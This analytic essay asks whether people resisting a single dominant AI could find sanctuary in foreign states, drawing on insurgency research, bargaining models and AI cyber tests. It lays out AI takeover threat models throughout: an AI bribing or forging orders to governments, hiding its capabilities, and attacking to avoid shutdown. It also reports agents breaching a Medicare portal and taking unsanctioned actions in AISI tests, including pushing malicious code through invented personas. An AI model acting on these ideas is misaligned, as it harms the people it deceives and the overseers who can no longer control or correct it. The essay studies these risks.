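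Bombing can even make a host more committed to the insurgents. When Egypt fought royalist insurgents in North Yemen in the early 1960s, its air force also struck across the border in Saudi Arabia. According to RAND, the Saudis had stayed out of the war for its first six months, despite royalist pleas for aid. Once their villages came under attack, they began to fund the insurgency, and that was enough to bring the war to a standstill.

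### Sanctuary in the wider record

RAND's study of 89 insurgencies can help test whether sanctuary usually matters as much as it seems to have in Afghanistan. Among the wars that had reached an outcome, including mixed results such as settlements, insurgents with sanctuary won 23 of 52 and those without it won 3 of 22. RAND also distinguished voluntary sanctuary, which included shelter the host merely tolerated, from involuntary sanctuary.

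| Sanctuary abroad | Insurgents won | Mixed result | Government won | Still under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 20 | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| Involuntary | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| None | 3 | 5 | 13 | 8 |

(The bottom row adds up to 21 finished wars, not the 22 in RAND's text.)

RAND concludes that insurgents with involuntary sanctuary did no better than the average for all 89 wars, most of which involved voluntary sanctuary or none. They did somewhat better than insurgents with no sanctuary, winning 3 of 10 finished wars instead of 3 of 21, but ten wars are far too few to settle the question. About half of the groups with involuntary sanctuary also had little or no other outside support, so a lack of weapons and money may explain their losses. RAND suspects that sanctuary matters mainly as a sign of wider help from a state.

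Its regression, which weighs a dozen factors, fits that suspicion. State support for the insurgents was comfortably significant by the usual statistical test, while sanctuary just missed significance. Since hosts often supply the fighters they shelter, the two effects are hard to separate.

The coding also rests on judgement. RAND's analysts and research assistants rated each war in two surveys in 2006, and they tended to rate factors they knew little about near the middle of the scale. They started from an existing list of conflicts with at least 1,000 deaths, which leaves out every rebellion that failed before reaching that toll. If those early failures mostly lacked a refuge, the study understates the value of having one.

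RAND rightly warns that its findings are correlations and should not be used to predict the outcome of a particular war. When it applied its regression to the 16 wars then under way, it rated the government the likely winner in 14 and expected mixed results in the other two. Afghanistan was one of the 16, and the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021.

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson's larger study of 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005 points the same way. According to CSIS, 70 per cent of groups with external support won or negotiated a settlement, compared with 28 per cent of groups without it. The study counts a foreign patron, a rear base across a border, or both as external support, so the gap can't be attributed to sanctuary alone. Patrons may also prefer to back groups that already look likely to win, which would widen the gap even if the support made no difference.

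According to Salehyan's research, rebels mostly find sanctuary with rivals of the government they are fighting, or with neighbours too weak to keep them out. Unlike weak neighbours, rivals usually shelter rebels voluntarily, so if RAND's pattern holds, they are much better hosts.

A willing host can also change its mind, and insurgents may not survive if it does. Yugoslavia willingly sheltered Greek communist rebels in the late 1940s, and much of their weaponry and supplies came through it. In 1948 the Greek army repeatedly drove the rebels from their mountain bases, but they recovered across the border and returned. Then Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, quarrelled with Stalin, and the Greek communists kept their ties to Moscow. Tito closed the border in July 1949. Albania continued to shelter the rebels but could not make up for the loss of Yugoslav support, and the war was over by the end of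 the year.

RAND gives Tito only part of the credit. The Greek army had grown to nearly 200,000 men and was fighting much better, and the rebels, with about a tenth as many, had mistakenly tried to hold ground against it. Still, the Greek government was rid of its most troublesome sanctuary without sending a soldier into Yugoslavia. An AI that could not occupy a host state would presumably look for a similar quarrel to exploit, or try to start one.

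## Would any government gain by sheltering a single AI's enemies?

Tito closed Yugoslavia's border to the Greek rebels because his own interests had changed, without being forced to by an army. A single AI could try to change the interests of every possible host at once. If governments still make their own decisions, even though the AI has access to all their networks, would any of them gain by sheltering its enemies? Whether a government would keep control of its ministries is a separate problem.

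### Nowhere to flee

The argument that a worldwide AI's enemies would have no refuge resembles one Edward Gibbon made about Rome in *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire*, a chapter of his eighteenth-century history of the empire's decline. The Europe of his own day had many independent states, so a man who angered one ruler could cross a frontier and find safety, a new fortune and perhaps the means of revenge. The Roman empire "filled the world", and once a single man ruled it, the world became "a safe and dreary prison for his enemies".

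Rome did have neighbours, but Gibbon wrote that a fugitive who crossed the frontier would find ocean, desert, hostile tribes whose language he did not know, and "dependent kings" who would gladly hand him over in exchange for the emperor's protection. So a world with many governments can still offer no refuge if each government gains more from the strongest power's favour than from the gratitude of that power's enemies.

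Parthia, Rome's rival to the east, did take in Romans, so Gibbon overstated his case. Quintus Labienus was at the Parthian court when his side lost a Roman civil war in 42 BC. He stayed, and two years later he helped lead a Parthian army into Roman Syria. Parthia could shelter him because it was strong enough to fight Rome. If there were only one AI, no government would be as strong against it as Parthia was against Rome.

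The economist Bryan Caplan worries about a world with no outside states for a different reason. In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last. He argues that failure alone does not explain it, since communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened under new leaders, who Caplan thinks had lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off from such comparisons, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world state would have no rivals and no freer countries to compare itself with, so it could stagnate safely.

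Caplan put a 5 per cent chance on a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and then lasting for a thousand more. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not decrease, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. He admits these are guesses, but they show that he thinks the risk depends heavily on whether other countries exist.

Caplan discusses other countries mainly as examples and competitors, and says little about them as places to hide. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* addresses escape more directly, warning that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Caplan's explanation of how regimes weaken also applies poorly to an AI, which need not grow old or choose a successor and would not obviously be demoralised by the sight of happier people elsewhere.

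Caplan doubted that a single AI would come to dominate. Bostrom had suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough to do so. If he is right, several rival AI systems are more likely than a single dominant one.

Neither man's argument fully fits a world where nearly two hundred governments still make their own decisions, though those governments might all behave like Gibbon's dependent kings.

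### A promise that nobody can enforce

A government that watched an AI overrun its neighbour might expect to be next, and so have a reason to help anyone still fighting. The AI could respond by offering to spare any country that handed the fighters over, but the government may not be able to trust that offer. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot make its promise of future restraint believable.

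In the best-known account, *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen at all, since war is destructive and there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose an AI and a government are disputing something worth 100 points a year (all the numbers here are invented). The AI has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. Counting only this year, war is worth 60 points to the AI and 20 to the government, so both would be better off with any peaceful split that gives the AI between 60 and 80 points.

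Fearon gives two main reasons why rational opponents might fight anyway. One is that they hide their real strength and resolve to get better terms. In 1904 Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it believed Japan would not dare attack. Japan had better intelligence about the Russian army than Russia had about Japan's, but states rarely publicise their war plans.

The other reason is the commitment problem. Suppose the AI is getting stronger and is certain to win any war from next year on. The most it can offer the government now is all 100 points for this year, because next year nothing will stop it from taking everything. If the government fights now, it has a 30 per cent chance of keeping the 100 points this year and every year after. Over four years that is worth 120 points, or 110 after subtracting the 10 lost to the war, so the government would rather fight now than accept even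 the AI's best offer. A promise that bound the AI next year would make both sides better off, but nobody could enforce it.

Concessions can make the problem worse. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give Stalin some small islands he wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union attacked. A host that handed over resistance fighters would be making this kind of concession, because it would give up people who might later have helped defend it.

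*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) applies this logic to people and AI in general. In the model, people can halt the AI's growth after a first period, and they do so if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off. Both sides may lose from the halt. A binding promise would avoid that loss, but the AI might later outthink whoever was enforcing it. Mohseni also shows that a very capable AI may have good reason to hide its capabilities, so governments could easily miss the moment to act.

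Some promises to spare a country might still be believable, because attacking it would not be worth the trouble. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a steady reward and faces a fixed chance in each period that people will switch it off. It can remove that danger for good by attacking, but it loses a fixed amount of reward once if it does. In his example, the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per period, and the AI values each period's reward 1 per cent less than the one before. Cooperating is then worth about 50 periods of reward, and attacking is worth 99 minus the loss, so the AI attacks if the loss is below roughly 49 periods of reward. That threshold falls to about 8 periods if the chance of shutdown is 0.1 per cent, and if the chance is zero, the AI does not attack.

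Saklakov models a single human authority, so applying his model to one country among many is an inference. Applied this way, the model suggests that a country that poses no threat to the AI might be fairly safe, and that sheltering the resistance would make it more of a threat. However, the AI in the model has no use for anyone's land or electricity. An AI with open-ended goals would want those whether or not the country threatened it.

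An AI that still had to deal with many governments might also keep its early promises, since betraying one would warn the others. This incentive would weaken as fewer independent governments remained.

The commitment problem gives a government a reason to resist only while resistance can achieve something. Once the AI is certain to win, a government gains nothing by fighting, even if it distrusts all of the AI's promises. The reason to shelter fighters is therefore strongest while the AI is already frightening but can still lose.

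### The host's sums

A simple rule brings these considerations together. A host shelters fighters if:

aid + reduction in its own danger > expected punishment + payment it forgoes

The punishment includes only harm the host would not have suffered anyway, and the payment is what the adversary would give the host for expelling the fighters. In the table, 100 points stands for the host losing its independence. All the values are invented and show only which terms would change and in which direction.

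| | Pakistan, 1980s | Host that trusts the AI's promise | Host that expects to be next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reduction in its own danger | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Expected punishment | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Payment it forgoes | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Gains minus costs | +9 | −24 | +2 |

In the Pakistani column, the 10 means the generals believed the Afghan fighters cut the chance of a Soviet conquest by ten percentage points. The punishment is mostly raids and bombings, with a small chance of invasion. Zia limited it by keeping the war at the "right temperature". Moscow could offer little that Pakistan wanted, so the forgone payment is small.

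A government sheltering the resistance would receive less aid if the adversary were a single AI, because no rival superpower would be left to provide it. Only the resistance and other frightened governments could contribute. The reward for refusing shelter could be much larger, since an AI might offer money, medicine, technology or help against a hated neighbour. Washington would not give Pakistan that kind of help against India, but an AI with no ties to Delhi could.

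A government that trusts the AI therefore has almost no reason to shelter the AI's enemies. Distrust changes this mainly by giving the government less to lose. If the government thinks the AI will attack it no matter what it does, a reward it may not survive to use is worth little, and punishment only brings the attack forward.

The +2 in the last column depends on the assumption that the fighters cut the chance of an AI takeover by five percentage points. If they cut it by only two, the total becomes −1 and the host turns them away. Nobody knows whether a few thousand people in one country's mountains could make that much difference. If they could not, even a government that expects to be next might do better to take the money.

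Each government would also prefer that another country took in the fighters, because their presence there might make every other country a little safer, while the punishment would fall mostly on the host. Other governments could compensate the host with aid, as the United States and Saudi Arabia did for Pakistan, but they would have to organise it on networks the AI could read.

### Do states resist the strongest power?

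Balancing means joining others against the strongest power, and bandwagoning means siding with it. McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, sets out the case for expecting states to balance. No higher authority protects them, so they build up their own forces or form alliances against a rival that threatens to become overwhelmingly powerful. If he is right, an AI's enemies should have many potential hosts.

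The historical record is less encouraging. Most of the evidence for balance of power theory comes from modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight cases from outside modern Europe, spanning more than 2,000 years, and found no general tendency towards a balance of power. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), covers cases from Assyria, Persia, Rome, India, China, the Americas and East Asia.

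One of the clearest failures to contain a common threat was in ancient China, where the state of Qin had six major rivals that could probably have contained it together. They formed alliances several times, but Qin bribed or threatened the members separately, and by 221 BC it had conquered all of them. Each rival had hoped the others would do the fighting, and some were more worried about another neighbor than about Qin. An AI that could talk privately to every government at once would be well placed to use the same tactics.

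Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* summarises its author's review of four books on balance-of-power theory. The review concludes that the stronger versions of the theory do not survive the evidence, although a weak version might. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth found little sign of balancing even against the United States at the height of its dominance, according to the introduction to *World Out of Balance* (2011), a journal issue about their book. The American case is a poor guide to an AI, though, because most governments never feared that the United States would conquer them.

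All this evidence concerns whether enough states united to stop a conqueror, but a single willing host might be enough to shelter a resistance for some years. No coalition contained Rome, yet Labienus found shelter in Parthia. The record suggests that an AI would not have to face a grand alliance, but it is weaker evidence on whether every government would give in.

A nonhuman enemy might unite people who would otherwise stay divided. Caplan mentions the writer Robert Wright, who thought an alien invasion would make world government a respectable idea overnight. The closest parallel in recorded history is probably the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, and the people already living there did not unite against them.

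### Allies for the conqueror

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses three conquerors who had local allies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The people of Tlaxcala fought him at first, then joined him against their old enemies, the Aztecs. When the Aztec capital fell in 1521, most of the besieging army was indigenous. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru with fewer than 200 men at the end of an Inca civil war, and several peoples under Inca rule took his side. Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, took Goa in 1510 with the help of a local privateer.

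Kokotajlo concludes from the conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso that an AI might be able to take over with only a moderate lead in technology if it was also good at strategy and at finding allies. Disease did much of the damage in Mexico and Peru, but it cannot explain Afonso's successes. Three famous conquerors are still a biased sample, because failed expeditions are easier to forget.

The Tlaxcalans' choice was not obviously foolish. Spain gave them privileges that lasted for generations, so a conqueror's promise is sometimes worth something. But they had joined Cortés to defeat a neighbour they feared, and they became subjects of a power they had never heard of a few years earlier. Rivalry between neighbours gave Afghan fighters their most durable shelter, but it could also give an AI its first allies, because a government today could make a choice like the Tlaxcalans' if it hated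 the state next door more than it feared the AI.

A government could go further and in effect give the AI sanctuary by hosting its computers. If other countries were trying to switch the AI off, it would need land, electricity and guards, and it could pay well for them. The offer would appeal most to governments with cheap power and few allies, much like the governments with little to lose that Gloor imagined receiving an AI's source code.

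A government that hosts the AI's computers and could cut their power might also be able to hide a few of the AI's enemies. Pakistan had both American supply lines and the Taliban leadership on its territory. But the AI would have more reason to watch a country hosting its computers than almost any other, and it would probably start building replacements elsewhere.

### What a host could withhold

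Pakistan could close the road from Karachi, but what could a host deny an AI? Mohseni argues that people have two kinds of leverage over an AI that does not care about them: it may need things they supply, and they may be able to damage it if bargaining fails. His model adds the two together.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without human help, and that people could destroy another 10 per cent in a conflict. The AI would then rather leave people up to 40 per cent of all resources than break off relations. If people need 35 per cent to live as well as they did before AI, a tolerable bargain is possible. Once robots can do everything the AI needs, it would concede at most 10 per cent, which is too little for that bargain. Even the 10 per cent would shrink as the AI grew, because the same damage would be a smaller share of its output.

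Even if a bargain is possible, it is not guaranteed. In Mohseni's model, an AI with enough bargaining power pays people only enough to keep them working or to keep them from breaking off talks. Either amount can be less than they had before AI.

The model mostly treats humanity as one party, but Mohseni also has a result about groups, which matters more to a host. If the AI can get the same thing from several suppliers, they undercut each other until each receives no more than it would have had without a deal. Only a supplier the AI cannot replace keeps its leverage. A country with copper or hydroelectric power therefore has little protection if other countries can supply the same thing. Copper exporters could agree to act together, but each would be tempted to break the agreement, as Qin's rivals broke theirs.

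The best candidates today are the few places that make the most advanced chips or the machines used to produce them. They would be awkward refuges because they are rich, crowded and full of networked equipment, and an AI would watch them closely. Most of the remote, mountainous countries where people could hide more easily supply nothing an AI could not buy elsewhere.

The AI might leave alone a country that has nothing it wants. Mohseni accepts that an AI need not make people worse off if it can get everything it wants without taking anything from them, but he doubts that an AI with open-ended goals would stop at what it could get that way. Even such an AI would presumably turn to a poor and barren country late, though sheltering fighters could make it act sooner.

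### Hosts that cannot choose

A host too weak to expel anyone may offer the longest-lasting shelter from a single AI, because it could not catch fugitives and trade them away as Gibbon's dependent kings could. No source makes this claim, which is inferred from how the other kinds of shelter would fail. To close such a haven without force, the AI would have to win over many local leaders, some of whom might distrust each other or not use telephones.

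The AI's other option would be to strengthen the host government with money, drones and the location of every camp. American support for Pakistan's army did not clear the tribal areas of militants. An AI might choose targets better, but it would still need soldiers to enter the valleys and stay there, unless it had machines that could do the job.

Sanctuary in territory a government doesn't control is the hardest for the AI to end by buying off that government, but it is also the least useful to the people sheltering there. In RAND's study, insurgents with such involuntary sanctuary won less often than those whose hosts let them stay. A government that can't police an area usually can't defend it either, and it has no reason to arm the people there. If its neighbours have all sided with the AI, nobody else is likely to arm them.

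## Could a host keep its networks and territory out of an AI's reach?

To carry out a decision to shelter an AI's enemies, a government needs accurate reports, a way to get orders to its soldiers, and a way to pay for fuel. An AI inside the country's networks could interfere with all of these. How badly would depend on whether its reach was limited to observing or extended to disrupting systems, directing people and machines, or applying physical force.

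### A watched host can still say no

Governments have kept their independence while a foreign power read their secret messages for decades. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, and rigged the machines so they could read the governments' messages. The Washington Post, which exposed the operation in 2020, named Iran and Pakistan among the customers. Iran still held American embassy staff hostage for 444 days, and Pakistan built a nuclear weapon despite American efforts to stop it.

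Observation is much more dangerous for the people in hiding. ISI housed some of the Taliban's leaders, so somebody at ISI knew their addresses. If American intelligence could have read those addresses on a computer, the leaders would have been in danger without any change in Pakistani policy. A watched host might protect fighters best by keeping no records of them, or by choosing not to learn where they are.

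A host may also fail to notice an intruder. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent's task was to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept any access afterwards.

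OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after that. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, an OpenAI executive later agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email, and called the breach "not super-sophisticated". This was a small intrusion into a statistics website, far short of control of a government. But if a rich state can miss it, a poorer host could hardly be confident that nobody was reading its files.

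### Disruption is expensive, but governments have coped

In November 2026 a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, Britain's largest government department by spending. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that the department's online services were taken offline as a precaution and were still down several days later, but that it kept paying pensions and benefits. The prime minister said the attackers had used AI tools but did not say how, so the attack reveals little about what AI can do. It is still a fair example of a state that lost some services but kept control of its decisions.

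Costa Rica fared worse in 2022, when a criminal gang disabled its tax and customs systems for weeks and a second attack forced hospitals to go back to paper records. The president declared a national emergency, but the government refused to pay the ransom. Old equipment and staff who remember how to use it can be an advantage. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand within about six hours.

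A hostile AI could keep this up for much longer. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that recent AI-assisted attacks exploited old weaknesses but were faster, more persistent and cheaper. An AI could disrupt every ministry for months and offer to stop as soon as the host expelled the fighters. This would punish the host as bombing or sanctions would. The government could still refuse, though its people might come to blame the fighters for the blackouts.

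### When the orders come from the AI

A host stops being a separate actor at some point in the third degree of reach, when the AI can direct the host's people and machines. For example, a president might order the border police to let a group of fugitives through. If the AI can block that order, send a different one in the president's name, and falsely report that the police obeyed, the president no longer governs the border and may not know it. The host also loses control of its treasury if it can pay only the officials the AI approves of, and a nuclear-armed host loses control of its warheads if the AI can block or forge the orders that control them.

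Drawing the line at this point is an inference, since no source does so. In practice the change would probably be gradual. Control of the border police, the intelligence service and the president's morning briefing might be enough for an AI to ruin a sanctuary, even if it did not control the rest of the government.

People sometimes obey false orders. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which his finance chief and other colleagues were AI-generated fakes. But that deception only had to fool one employee for a short time. To run a ministry this way, an AI would have to keep fooling people who meet in corridors and know each other's habits. A suspicious minister could send an aide to ask in person, which is slow but is how every government worked before the telegraph.

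The best public evidence on whether an AI could take over a network comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, ending in full takeover. AISI estimated that the attack would take people about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 in May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the simulated networks as small and undefended, with the attacker already inside, which made them easy targets.

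By December AISI had built a harder network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while an older model never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. However, a setup error had started both models further inside the network than AISI intended, and AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards.

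Peter Haigh, an NCSC official, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, and said it was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Ministry networks in a poor host state are probably among the less secure.

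Tests on the real internet are rarer, and the most informative one was accidental. In July 2026 AISI gave several models a hacking challenge, with internet access and the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that another agent had left for them.

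The maintainer refused the code, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm and found no resulting harm. AISI admitted that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It is encouraging for a host state that one careful person was enough to stop the worst attempt, but an AI could try the same thing on each of a government's thousands of officials.

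None of these incidents came close to lasting control of a government. AISI's simulated attacks end when the attacker has taken over the network. An AI ruling a country would have to keep control afterwards, while officials noticed strange payments and technicians tried to remove it. It is unknown whether an AI could do that for months. But the April results from undefended networks were out of date by December, so a host would be unwise to assume that AI still can't do what it couldn't do last year.

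### Buying computers from the adversary

An AI would already have access to a ministry that used it to draft orders and summarise reports. Few governments could avoid this risk by building everything at home. In 2025 researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations used for AI work.

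Other counts show a similar concentration. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure (computing that customers rent over the internet) in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the majority of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

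A supplier can cut off a customer without being hostile. In July 2025 Microsoft blocked Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by a Russian company, from its own email and documents. The European Union had sanctioned Nayara, but India had not. Nayara sued and got its service back within days. A host whose supplier had come under the AI's control could not expect a court to help.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, is mainly about people who might use AI to seize power, for instance by making a country's AI systems secretly loyal to them. It argues that a government and its army should buy AI from several independent developers, so that one corrupted system cannot take control of everything and the others might help to catch it. The same precaution could work against a misaligned AI, but only if the suppliers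 really were independent.

Suppose a government has three suppliers and each has a 10 per cent chance of being under the AI's control (the numbers are invented). If the chances are independent, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.1 per cent. If half of each supplier's risk instead comes from a shared cause, such as a common chip or a model that all three copied, that chance rises to just over 5 per cent, about fifty times higher. If a single AI had already got into every large supplier, buying from three of them would give no protection.

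More suppliers also mean more chances of a leak. If compromises are independent, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one of the three suppliers is compromised, compared with 10 per cent for a single supplier. If all three could read the address of a safe house, one compromised supplier would be enough to give it away. Using several suppliers would therefore help a host keep control of its army, but the host should not let any of them see where fugitives are.

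A host could also download a model that its developer has released freely and run it on its own machines. Nobody abroad could then switch it off or read what officials typed into it. But the host would still need imported chips and could not reliably tell what goals the model had learned in training.

### What disconnection costs

Iran has come closest to showing that a large, modern country can disconnect from the global internet at will. Its government spent years building a domestic network for banks, state services and messaging, so that some of these could keep working without outside connections. In November 2019 it cut most Iranians off from the global internet for about a week during protests. It did so again in June 2025, during the war with Israel, and said it was preventing cyberattacks. Hackers had just disabled services at a large state bank and destroyed about $90 million in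 cryptocurrency at an Iranian exchange.

Outside estimates of the cost of the 2019 shutdown ran from a few hundred million dollars to over a billion. A shutdown can badly disrupt a poorer country too. When the internet went off across Taliban-ruled Afghanistan in September 2025, airlines cancelled flights, banks could not make payments, and aid agencies lost touch with their staff. Service came back after about two days.

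In North Korea, this isolation is permanent. Most people there who can get online at all can use only a domestic network, and the state lets a small elite reach the global internet. In early 2022 an American hacker, Alejandro Caceres, repeatedly knocked most of the country's public websites offline from his home, in revenge for a North Korean attempt to hack him. Probably few North Koreans noticed. A closed network seems to protect daily life from disruption, though it is also one of many reasons North Koreans live poorly.

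Even North Korea has kept some connections to the outside world. The FBI blamed its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and they would have needed internet access to do it. The country also depends on China for nearly all its trade. If an AI controlled the Chinese side of that trade, it could put pressure on Pyongyang without breaking into any North Korean computers.

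Disconnected equipment is not always safe either. Iran kept the computers at its Natanz uranium plant off the internet, but the Stuxnet virus still got in, probably on a portable drive, and wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. In Lebanon, Hezbollah switched to pagers partly because Israel could track its members' phones. Israel had secretly made the pagers with explosives inside, and in September 2024 it detonated thousands of them at once. Anyone who replaces one kind of equipment with another may unknowingly buy the replacement from the adversary.

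Partial separation looks more realistic for a host than leaving the internet altogether. The NCSC has given ordinary organisations similar advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh told them to remove internet access from systems that do not need it, and to take old systems offline if nobody can monitor or repair them properly. A host could keep its shops and airports connected while dealing with the resistance on paper and by word of mouth.

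Pakistan's ISI armed the Afghan fighters of the 1980s without the internet, using trucks, mules and officers who met the commanders in person. A government could presumably do so again, though many of its soldiers would have to learn the methods. The trucks would be harder to hide, because an AI might see them by satellite or notice the fuel purchases.

### Mountains, fences and drones

Fighters who stay off the networks still need somewhere to hide. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) examined 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. They estimated that an otherwise typical country had a 13.2 per cent chance of civil war over a decade if about half of it was mountainous, and 6.5 per cent if it had no mountains. They argue that rough terrain helps small bands of rebels hide from stronger government forces. But their estimates concern whether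 wars start, not how long a refuge lasts, and they come from a period when hardly any army had armed drones.

Drones have made mountains less safe to hide in. Asfandyar Mir (2018), in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?*, argues that the American campaign in Waziristan did serious damage to al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban between 2008 and 2014. He says it worked because the Americans had detailed information about the people living there and acted on it quickly. Fighters had to move and communicate less, and they worried constantly about informers. Mir takes a more favourable view of drones than RAND did in 2010. His argument should worry anyone hiding from an AI, which would probably act on information even faster.

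Terrain still made some difference. In an October 2010 letter, Osama bin Laden advised his men to leave Waziristan, where he thought the Americans knew the ground too well. He suggested the Afghan province of Kunar, because its mountains, rivers and trees gave better cover. He advised those who stayed to travel only under heavy cloud. Steep valleys can also block the radio signals that control a drone from the ground, but a satellite link avoids this problem, and a drone that needs no link might avoid it too.

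From 2017 Pakistan fenced most of its roughly 2,600-kilometre border with Afghanistan, with two rows of wire, cameras and hundreds of forts, at a cost of about $500 million, but militants have kept crossing. A camera can only raise the alarm, and someone then has to reach the place before the intruders have gone. An AI could watch all the cameras at once without getting tired, but it would still need a response to arrive in time.

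Air power also needs support on the ground. The US Air Force has said that it took about 168 people to keep one Predator drone flying around the clock. An AI could replace the pilots and the analysts who watch the video, but it would need capable robots or human helpers to refuel, arm and repair the aircraft, along with an airfield and spare parts.

An AI could strike targets in the host's territory with aircraft based elsewhere. In July 2022 an American drone killed bin Laden's successor, Ayman al-Zawahiri, on a balcony in Kabul, almost a year after the last American troops had left Afghanistan. The Taliban were willing hosts and their government used very little technology, but this did not protect him. A neighbour that had sided with the AI could supply the airfield and the mechanics. Disconnecting its own networks would not protect the host from such strikes, so it would need air defences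 or some way to deter its neighbour.

Killing one person is much easier than holding a valley. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and its surviving soldiers using only drones and ground robots, but people controlled the machines and the position was small. Building a force of machines that could search villages and stay through the winter would be a far larger undertaking.

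### Six years without a phone

Bin Laden lived in the town of Abbottabad for nearly six years, until the American raid of 2011, in a house with no telephone line or internet connection. The household burned its rubbish. He wrote letters on a computer and gave them to a courier on portable drives, and the courier drove well away from the house before switching on a phone. These precautions kept him hidden for years despite a very expensive manhunt.

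Bin Laden's precautions failed because he still needed a courier to carry his letters. American intelligence slowly identified the courier, traced him through a phone call in 2010 and followed his car to the house. The precautions themselves then looked suspicious, because a large, expensive house with high walls and no phone or internet was odd. Even so, the CIA never got a clear look at bin Laden before the raid, and President Obama later said he had thought the odds were about even that bin Laden was there.

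In June 2025, Israel bombed a secret meeting of Iran's top security council after tracking the bodyguards' phones, according to The New York Times. The leaders had left their own phones behind. Everyone near a hidden person has to follow the security rules, and a larger group has more people who might break them.

Hiding this way also made bin Laden a weak commander. *Letters from Abbottabad* (Lahoud et al., 2012), which analyses 17 documents from his household, describes his frustration with affiliated groups he could not control. He complained about attacks that killed Muslim civilians, but his letters travelled slowly and the groups often ignored them. One man could survive under these conditions, but a resistance that had to train recruits, buy weapons and plan attacks would need many more couriers, each of whom an AI could try to follow.

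Being offline is less suspicious where many of the neighbours are offline too. If an AI searched a district of 100,000 houses for homes with no phone or internet traffic, it could examine each one closely if it found 100, but would learn very little if it found 40,000. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, nearly all of them in low- and middle-income countries. A fugitive would be much less conspicuous in a village where hardly anyone has a connection than in an expensive house in Abbottabad, though there are fewer such villages every year.

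## Would nuclear weapons protect a host from an AI?

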